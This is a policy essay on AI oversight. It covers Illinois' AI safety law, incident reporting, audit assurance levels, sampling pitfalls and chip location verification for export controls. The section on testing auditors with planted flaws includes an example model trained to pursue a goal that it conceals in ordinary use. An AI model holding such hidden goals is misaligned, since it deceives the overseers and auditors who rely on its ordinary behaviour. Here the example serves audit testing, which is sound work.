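AI laws in California and New York, like parts of the European Union's AI Act, rely mainly on developers to report on themselves. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, risk assessments and incident reports among the common duties.

Illinois imposed similar duties in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI models, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

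A state could cheaply test part of an incident-reporting rule by staging a mock incident at a company, telling only one or two executives beforehand, and measuring how long the report takes to arrive. This drill would show whether staff recognise an incident and know whom to tell, but not whether the company would report something it wanted to hide.

To estimate how much goes unreported, regulators need a second source, such as incidents that outside researchers or whistleblowers discover. Biologists use a similar comparison to count the fish in a lake. If developers report *a* incidents, outsiders find *b*, and *c* incidents appear on both lists, the total is roughly

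*a* × *b* / *c*

With 40 developer reports, 20 outside discoveries and 10 incidents on both lists, the estimated total is 80 incidents, so developers have reported about half. The true total is probably higher, because the formula assumes the two lists are independent, but conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both and incidents that a company hides well may appear on neither.

A legislature can reasonably pass an AI reporting law without a field test, because incomplete reporting is usually better than none. It does harm mainly when someone treats a lack of reports as proof that nothing has gone wrong.

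### What Illinois will ask of auditors

Developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as having no equivalent in the California or New York laws. The bill also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

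Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits become compulsory a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives developers time to prepare. It would also give the state time to run trial audits at one or two companies and use the results to decide what access auditors need. Nobody can say how often an Illinois audit finds a violation until auditors have carried some out.

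Some limits of compliance audits are clear without a field test. An audit checks whether a company meets its obligations, many of which depend on the company's own framework, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A large developer would probably worry more about public embarrassment than about either fine.

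Two other arrangements depend on promises. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for an external auditor, and leading developers have pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Embedded evaluators share some of the advantages of the permanent inspectors at Votkinsk, who saw problems as they arose and got to know their hosts. But a company can withdraw a pledge, and a promise of access doesn't show what an auditor or evaluator would be able to find.

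Federal law may eventually cover the same issues. On 19 November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of powerful AI models. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the bill would set a national minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. Illinois could then probably keep its audits, and other states could learn from them.

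### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal for such audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), predates the Illinois law by six months. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification with deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

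The proposal covers the whole company, including models used only internally, because testing one model in isolation can miss risks that come from the computers, the staff or how managers make decisions. It also grades audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the audit involves | Whether it is possible now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy reliance on what the company supplies, and conclusions mainly about a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
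| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

An agreement between rival states would need something close to level 4, because each side's main fear is that the other will deceive it. Level 1 and 2 audits can still be useful preparation. Auditors learn which records matter, companies learn how to show outsiders confidential information without it leaking, and both learn how long the work takes. But these audits don't show that the same auditors could catch a government hiding a training run.

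Brundage and his co-authors take a middle position on testing. They would introduce the lower audit levels at once, while the leading companies run early pilots of level 3 and later of level 4. This makes sense if everyone remembers which level an audit reached, but a newspaper report that a company "passed its safety audit" is unlikely to mention the level.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. An annual audit like the one in Illinois is better suited to things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions.

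### Testing the auditors with planted flaws

When an audit finds nothing wrong, the company may be sound or the auditors may have missed something. An organiser can find out which is more likely by planting a known flaw and checking whether the auditors find it, much as the organisers of the 1967 warhead test planted fakes.

To test an audit, someone outside the audit team plants a flaw in a copy of the company's system or records and seals a written description of the flaw. The auditors then audit the copy as usual, and the organiser compares their report with the description. Some teams should get a copy with no planted flaw. Auditors who know they may be in a test will look hard for a flaw, and without clean copies the organiser can't tell how often they report one that isn't there.

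| Where the flaw is | Example | What auditors would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its trainers have taught it to pursue a goal that it conceals in ordinary use | Long testing, and perhaps the training data and the model's internal calculations |
| A safeguard | A filter that company policy describes is switched off for some customers | The settings of the running system |
| The records | A safety test was never done, or the results come from an older version | Original logs and interviews with staff |

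If teams get different levels of access, the test also shows how much each kind of access adds. Without that evidence, a legislature would mostly be guessing about what access to require.

Testing only a few teams leaves the success rate uncertain. If eight teams out of ten find a flaw, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. If all ten teams looked for the same flaw, the results are good evidence about that flaw but very little evidence about any other. A regulator would learn more about auditing in general from a test that used ten different flaws.

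Flaws are also easier to find in a test than at a real company, because the test organiser gives auditors the right model. A real developer may be using many models and versions, so auditors first have to work out which ones to examine. If they find 80 per cent of the flaws in the models they examine, but examine only a quarter of the models in use, they will find about 20 per cent of the flaws overall. Staff who want to hide something can also delay handing over documents, prepare their answers and steer auditors towards parts of the business with fewer problems.

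A test inside a working company would come closer to these conditions. A few board members could arrange for a false entry in a set of safety records and see whether the outside auditors noticed it. They would have to use copies of the records or correct the entry before anybody relied on it, and nobody should switch off a real safeguard for the test.

Checking whether auditors find planted flaws would also be a good way to qualify them. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and a body to oversee auditors. A list of approved firms, such as California's auditor registry, is much better evidence of quality if firms must pass such a test to join and remain on it.

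### When the developer chooses the sample

Auditors cannot read every log, so they read a sample. If 1 per cent of records contain a violation, a sample of 300 gives at best a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and only if every record is equally likely to be selected. A developer that chooses the sample and knows where the violations are can exclude them all, which reduces the chance to zero even with 30,000 records.

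Most cases lie in between. Suppose a developer withholds 5 per cent of its logs as too sensitive and lets the auditors choose freely from the rest. They read 3,000 and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the violation rate in the available logs is probably below 0.1 per cent. But every withheld log could be a violation, so the upper bound for the whole company is about 5.1 per cent. Reading more of the available logs would hardly lower this bound, while access to half of the withheld ones would nearly halve it.

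A right to refuse individual records weakens an audit in a similar way. Suppose the auditors select 300 records at random, and the developer may refuse three of them without giving a reason. If 1 per cent of all records are violations, the sample will contain three on average, and the developer can refuse exactly those. The auditors will see a violation only if the sample contains four or more, which happens about 35 per cent of the time. Letting the developer refuse just 1 per cent of the sample therefore cuts the detection probability by almost two thirds.

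Samples can also mislead when nobody intends to cheat. A developer might supply logs from its public product because they are the easiest to export. Auditors would learn little from them about internal use, where the developer's newest models may be running with fewer safeguards. Logs from March may not represent a system that the company changed in April. If auditors always ask for the first week of the month, staff will learn to be careful in that week.

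Brundage and colleagues say that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Developers have therefore helped select the published assessments, which probably understate how often assessments find serious problems.

The order of the steps in an audit matters more than the size of the sample. The developer should first fix the full set of records, for example by handing over a coded fingerprint of each one. The auditors then draw the sample using random numbers that neither side controls. The developer should black out secrets only after the draw, and only in the records drawn. If it refuses to show a record, that should count as a failed check until the auditors can resolve it some other way. Managed access in the chemical weapons treaty works in much the same way, since the host may cover sensitive objects but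 cannot choose which rooms are inspected. Engineers have to check that the fingerprints cover every log, but the reason for this order is mathematical and needs no field test.

### How a delay limits distance

Verifying a chip's location is a narrower problem than verifying safety. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key that lets them prove their identity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a trusted "landmark" server, whose position the verifier knows, sends a chip a short message and times the reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. This method would require chipmakers to issue a firmware update and someone to set up landmark servers near the main data centre hubs.

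Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A message has to go to the chip and back, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds puts the chip no further away than

distance = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* km

A reply after 1 millisecond means the chip is within about 100 km. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make a signal in fibre travel faster. For a strict limit, the verifier should use the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, in case the owner uses a radio link.

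| Round trip | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km |

If a chip sold to a Malaysian company replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away. The method is much weaker near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip that replies to a server there in 2 milliseconds could be in either Vietnam or China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats network delay measurements as insufficient on their own and says regulators may need unusually high accuracy near borders.

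A slow or missing reply does not prove a violation, because the chip may be on a congested network or switched off for repairs. If one chip in 1,000 fails to reply in time on a given day for such reasons, a system that covers 100,000 chips will produce 100 false alarms a day. Only trials on real networks can show whether one in 1,000 is realistic.

The distance limit also applies to whatever device holds the key, which may not be the chip. A smuggler who could copy the key out of a chip could ship the chip to China and leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer the messages. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that stronger physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy. A red team with a laboratory and a supply of chips could test how hard the key is to extract.

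### What the trials have measured

Chip location verification began as desk analysis. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank IAPS, concluded that a software version was feasible and fairly cheap, and that it would be less precise than satellite navigation but harder to fake. Developers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

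*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a small trial that timed signals between a cloud machine and measurement points around the world, then compared the results with the machine's true location and 11 false ones. The timings were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones.

This is encouraging, but the score depends heavily on which false locations the researchers chose, since a site on another continent is easy to exclude and one nearby may be impossible. Nobody tried to forge a reply. Because the trial used only one true location, it also provides almost no evidence of how often the method would reject an honest owner. Of the 169 measurement points that replied, one reported a delay that was physically impossible for its registered position, so the register was probably wrong. This accidental finding may be the trial's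 most useful. The researchers could discard that point because the others agreed with each other. A regulator with only one or two measurement points near a data centre would have found the error harder to spot.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has much more experience than this, though little of it is public. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the company had privately demonstrated, but not yet released, a location feature that would come as an optional software update. The feature estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025, and CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data centre processors.

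That many chips should give a good estimate of the false alarm rate, if Nvidia publishes one. But they are poor evidence about smuggling, because customers who voluntarily install tracking software on their chips are probably not smuggling them.

Despite this work, a semiconductor trade association that includes Nvidia objected in March 2026 that tracking requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. The association had a point about evasion, since there was little public evidence on how well tracking would resist it. Its objection to the basic mechanism was weaker,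 and its own members were best placed to test that mechanism.

### Whether Congress put the study first

The first version of the bill, Office of Representative Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. A revised draft from July 2025, House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed a year and let companies use site audits or certificates instead. A House committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

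Huizenga (2026) offered the June 2026 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the annual defence bill. This version calls for a study before deployment.

| Deadline after the law takes effect | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin a study of possible methods and their costs |
| 210 days | Report to Congress and name the methods it plans to propose |
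| 270 days | Publish a proposed rule |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require the checks |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Review the methods, including what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale |

The study has to recommend methods that would effectively detect smuggling, but the text does not require a field test. Seven months would be enough for one, since timing replies from a few thousand chips takes days. The last deadline is strange because the department does not have to estimate the cost of evasion until a year after the checks become compulsory, although that cost largely determines whether the checks are worth having. Officials should ask a red team to examine this cost in the first seven months, which the text does not prevent.

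By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence package. Her sources said it had changed little, but Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it.

Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, and would visit customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce this or what happens to a customer who refuses.

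### Legislating first, and the risk of false assurance

The best argument for acting before a full trial is that the government now knows so little about where exported chips go that even a check that caught a third of those smuggled to China would be an improvement. A researcher told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the export control office has no reliable way to find out where a chip ends up once it has left the country. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that restricted chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

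Some things can also be learned only through use, such as how smugglers respond to a location check that matters to them. Engineers can fix many firmware faults with an update, so starting early is less risky than it would be with equipment that is hard to replace. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page supporting the bill, calls proposals for further study a delaying tactic. That is unfair as a general rule, but the suspicion is reasonable when the companies asking for more study could have published their own tests.

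Smugglers also tend to be easier to catch than a government that hides a few weapons. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that some shipments contain 10,000 chips and that the shell companies that buy them disappear. If half the chips on a customer's list are gone, an inspector who asks to see five of them at random has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. It is clear without a field test that site visits would catch this kind of fraud. A chip that never responds to a location check is also suspicious, because the maker has a record of selling it, whereas inspectors have no such record of an undeclared missile.

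The case against is that officials may trust a weak check and relax other controls. The June text could lead to this, because it would have the Commerce Department consider whether export rules could be more flexible for chips that have the new mechanisms. Suppose exports to risky countries doubled as a result, and smugglers got the same share as before. If the checks stopped less than half of the smuggling, more chips would reach China than if Congress had done nothing.

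It therefore makes sense to require the location checks early and relax the export rules late. A weak check does little harm if it is added to chips that the government would have let out anyway. Allowing new exports because of the check means relying on it, and a smuggled chip may be useful for years. The department should have its estimate of what evasion costs before it allows those exports.

Using the system in an international agreement would require changes that Congress has not considered. The June text exempts chips inside the United States, while an agreement with China would have to cover both countries. The Chinese government already distrusts the technology, and its internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Each side would also want to know that the other had not moved a landmark server or falsified its clock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for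 AI Compute* suggests that a chip could measure the delay itself and reveal only that it is in a permitted area, which might be easier for a suspicious host to accept.

Even a perfect location check would not show who uses the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any hardware. In November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for some shipments to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to such companies. Inspectors would still need methods such as recomputation to find out what the chips are calculating.
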